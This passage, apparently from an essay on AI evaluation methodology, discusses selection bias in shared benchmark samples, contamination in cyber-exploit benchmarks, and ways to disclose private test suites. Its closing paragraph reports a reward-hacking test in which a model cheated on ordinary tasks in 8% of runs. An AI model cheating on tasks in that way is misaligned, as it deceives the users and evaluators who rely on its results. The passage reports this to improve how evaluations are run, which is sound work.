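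With 20 of 226 tasks, f is 8.8%, the middle term is 3.21 and σ is 0.486. A correlation of 0.1 therefore produces an error of about 16 points. The table shows what different samples of 20 would imply about Astra, whose true pass rate is 38%.

| Solved among the 20 shared tasks | Sample pass rate | Error in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −38 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 25% | −13 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 40% | +2 | 0.01 |
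| 11 | 55% | +17 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 75% | +37 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 100% | +62 | 0.40 |

Here, even a correlation of 0.1 means that a solved task was about twice as likely to be shared as an unsolved one. The largest possible correlation is only 0.40.

Readers couldn't detect a bias of this size by looking at the sample. In a random draw from 226 tasks, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.07 in either direction, so 11 solved tasks out of 20 could be the result of bad luck or deliberate selection. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out, nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because that requires information about what is missing. Pollsters usually lack this information, but an evaluator has the results for every task and could publish the pass rate on the shared tasks next to the pass rate on the rest.

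A shared sample can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. Irregular's account of its Astra tests describes three challenges in detail, and Astra succeeded in all three. That is sensible for an article about what the model can do, but a reader who treated these cases as a sample would estimate a pass rate of 100%. A sample chosen for harmlessness could instead make a model look much weaker than it is, because an unsolved task doesn't reveal a flaw in anybody's product and is therefore safer to publish than a solved one.

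A sample can also represent the suite well for one model and badly for another. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges in FrontierCyber and 15% of the whole suite, so a sample of only Easy challenges would have given about the right pass rate for Sol. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, so the same sample would have overestimated its pass rate by about 25 points. Lee and Brumley found something similar in ExploitBench, where the type of flaw was a good predictor of how far publicly available models got but hardly mattered for the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator that describes a subset as representative should therefore check that it still is for each new generation of models.

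Meng developed the formula to explain errors in very large data sets. In one survey before the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, a sample of 2.3 million people would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. This is because, for a given correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population. The loss is much smaller for a suite of 226 tasks, where a chosen sample of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 is about as accurate as a random sample of nine.

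But the suite is itself a non-random sample of all the attacks somebody might attempt. If there were a million possible attacks and the standard deviation were the same, a correlation of only 0.005 between being in the suite and being solvable would produce an error of 16 points. Publishing every task would let readers check the suite's score, but it would do little to show how well that score represents attacks outside the suite.

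*Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises the use of Meng's framework to judge surveys because the framework covers only selection errors. Tests have other errors too, such as grading mistakes and refusals. Publishing a task can also cause later models to solve it (contamination), so even a random sample could become unrepresentative within a year or so.

### ExploitBench and its newer version

ExploitBench seems to be an example of contamination. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models on its 41 flaws. Only GPT-5.5 completed an attack, on one flaw, and only when it ran in its developer's own software. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, completed attacks on 18. In September, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on OpenAI's version, which uses 20 newer flaws.

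Contamination could have come from reports about the flaws themselves, some of which had been public for years, or from the benchmark and the published transcripts. OpenAI points to the old flaws, one of which Astra recalled during the test.

However, the 61-point gap doesn't measure how much contamination raised the score, because the two tests differ in other ways. The newer one includes official releases of the Chrome browser, which has more protections than its V8 engine alone. All 20 flaws are real, but OpenAI didn't select them for being exploitable, and it warns that some may not allow a complete attack under the test's rules. If eight didn't, for example, the highest possible score would be 60%, and Astra would have reached about two-thirds of it.

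The two scores also seem to count attempts differently. ExploitBench credits the best result from five attempts at each flaw. A score of 39.0% can't be a count of flaws out of 20, since 7 would be 35% and 8 would be 40%. It matches 78 out of 200, and Sol's two published scores on the same test, 5.5% and 11.5%, match 11 and 23 out of 200. This suggests OpenAI averaged ten runs per flaw, perhaps five against each of two targets.

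If so, the difference in counting could explain a large part of the gap or none of it. If Astra had a 39% chance of success in every run on every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five runs on 92% of the flaws, close to its ExploitBench score. If it instead always succeeded on 39% of the flaws and never on the rest, its best-of-five score would still be 39%. The success rate for each flaw would show which case is closer to the truth.

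Sol's results don't settle the question either. Its score on ExploitBench was 78.5%, so it fell even further than Astra's, but contamination, greater difficulty or both could explain the drop. The ExploitBench score also includes partial credit for incomplete attacks. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because a limit on cost would penalise models with expensive tokens, and a limit on time would penalise models whose servers were slow that day. However, a limit on turns also penalises some models, namely those that work in many small steps.

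To separate contamination from difficulty, an evaluator would first need to run both sets of flaws against the same target, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. The evaluator could then compare models with different training-data cutoffs. If contamination is the main cause, each model should do noticeably worse on flaws that became public after its own cutoff. If the newer flaws are harder, all the models should struggle with the same ones, regardless of cutoff.

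Contamination can't explain everything Astra did. During the newer test, it found and used two previously unreported flaws, so it can't have read about them. It also did well on SRE-Bench, whose programs were private. The perfect score on ExploitBench may exaggerate Astra's ability, but there is good independent evidence that it is real.

Keeping tasks private doesn't completely prevent this kind of ageing. FrontierCyber uses real products, and flaws in those products can become public or be fixed without anyone learning what Irregular's tasks are. Irregular therefore saves a dated version of the suite, called a snapshot, and compares models only if it ran them on the same snapshot at the same time. It gives the example of one model tested in June and another in September, whose results wouldn't be comparable even on the same snapshot because the tasks could have become easier in between.

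### Disclosing more without publishing the tasks

Evaluators have several ways to tell readers more about a suite while keeping most of its tasks secret.

| Method | What readers learn | What they still can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sample | What tasks look like in every group, including rare ones | The overall score, unless they know the size of each group |
| Plan of the suite | Coverage and weights | The quality of the tasks |
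| Results for each task | Precision, and whether the shared tasks are typical | What the tasks ask for |
| Review by a trusted outsider | Whether the tasks fit the threat, in the reviewer's opinion | How well founded that opinion is |
| Private tasks with public results | How many models compare on the same tests | Coverage and quality of the tasks |

For a stratified sample, the evaluator divides the suite into groups and draws tasks at random from each. This guarantees that the sample contains Elite challenges, but it would hardly improve the estimate of Astra's pass rate. Suppose FrontierCyber has 40 Easy, 100 Medium, 79 Hard and 7 Elite challenges. These numbers are a guess that matches the totals for both Sol and Astra, but other numbers would match too. A sample of 20 with the same proportions would have a standard error of about 10.0 points, compared with 10.4 for a simple random draw.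 The improvement is small because the difficulty Irregular predicted for a task is only weakly related to whether Astra can solve it.

Stratified samples can also mislead readers who don't know the size of each group and so can't adjust for it. If Irregular shared five tasks from each of the four bands, Astra's average pass rate on them would be about 33%, because Elite challenges would make up a quarter of the sample but only 3% of the suite.

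A published plan of the suite would list each category, its number of tasks, its weight in the final score and the threat it represents. OpenAI does part of this for Sandbox Bench, where it reports the number of targets and successes in each of three categories without naming the software. A plan would be even more useful in biology. OpenAI used a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to help identify five bottlenecks for the Critical threshold: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. All four of its automated tests for that threshold in the Astra card fall under novel design. A table matching the tests to the bottlenecks would make the gaps obvious. However, developers could then train their models for the listed categories and neglect the rest.

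Readers could answer many of the statistical questions if evaluators published results for each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* does this for a public set of hacking puzzles, with scores for eight models on each of 40 tasks. It displays 24 of the tasks, spread evenly across the range of difficulty. An evaluator with a private suite could publish the same kind of table with numbers in place of the tasks' names. FrontierCyber's table would have 226 rows. Readers could see whether Astra solved everything that Sol had solved, which tasks no model has ever solved, and whether the 20 shared tasks were easier than the others. If the table also showed which tasks were related, readers could work out a better standard error. Irregular would have to keep the categories broad, since a row labeled "text messages on a current phone, solved" would give attackers a useful hint.

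None of these methods shows whether the tasks are good. Somebody outside has to read them to judge that, as selected third parties did with OpenAI's biological attack scenarios and as STREAM recommends for details too dangerous to publish. The review is more convincing if the developer doesn't choose what the reviewer reads. For example, the evaluator could finalise its list of tasks and then let the reviewer draw a random sample and also read every task in the rarest and most dangerous category.

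Gray Swan writes the tests for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, withholds the items so that they stay out of training data, and says it publishes every result. By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Most of its featured tests measure safeguards or behaviour, but the same arrangement would work for capability tests. It prevents a common kind of selective reporting, in which a developer publishes only the tests on which its model looks safe.

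Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, 9 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, so readers can compare the three models only on the tests they have in common. Averages can also hide differences between scenarios. In the reward-hacking test, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. It might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, its developer could probably find the cause quickly by studying those two scenarios, and customers could avoid giving the model similar work. Gray Swan could show which case it is by publishing the rate for each scenario, without revealing the scenarios themselves.
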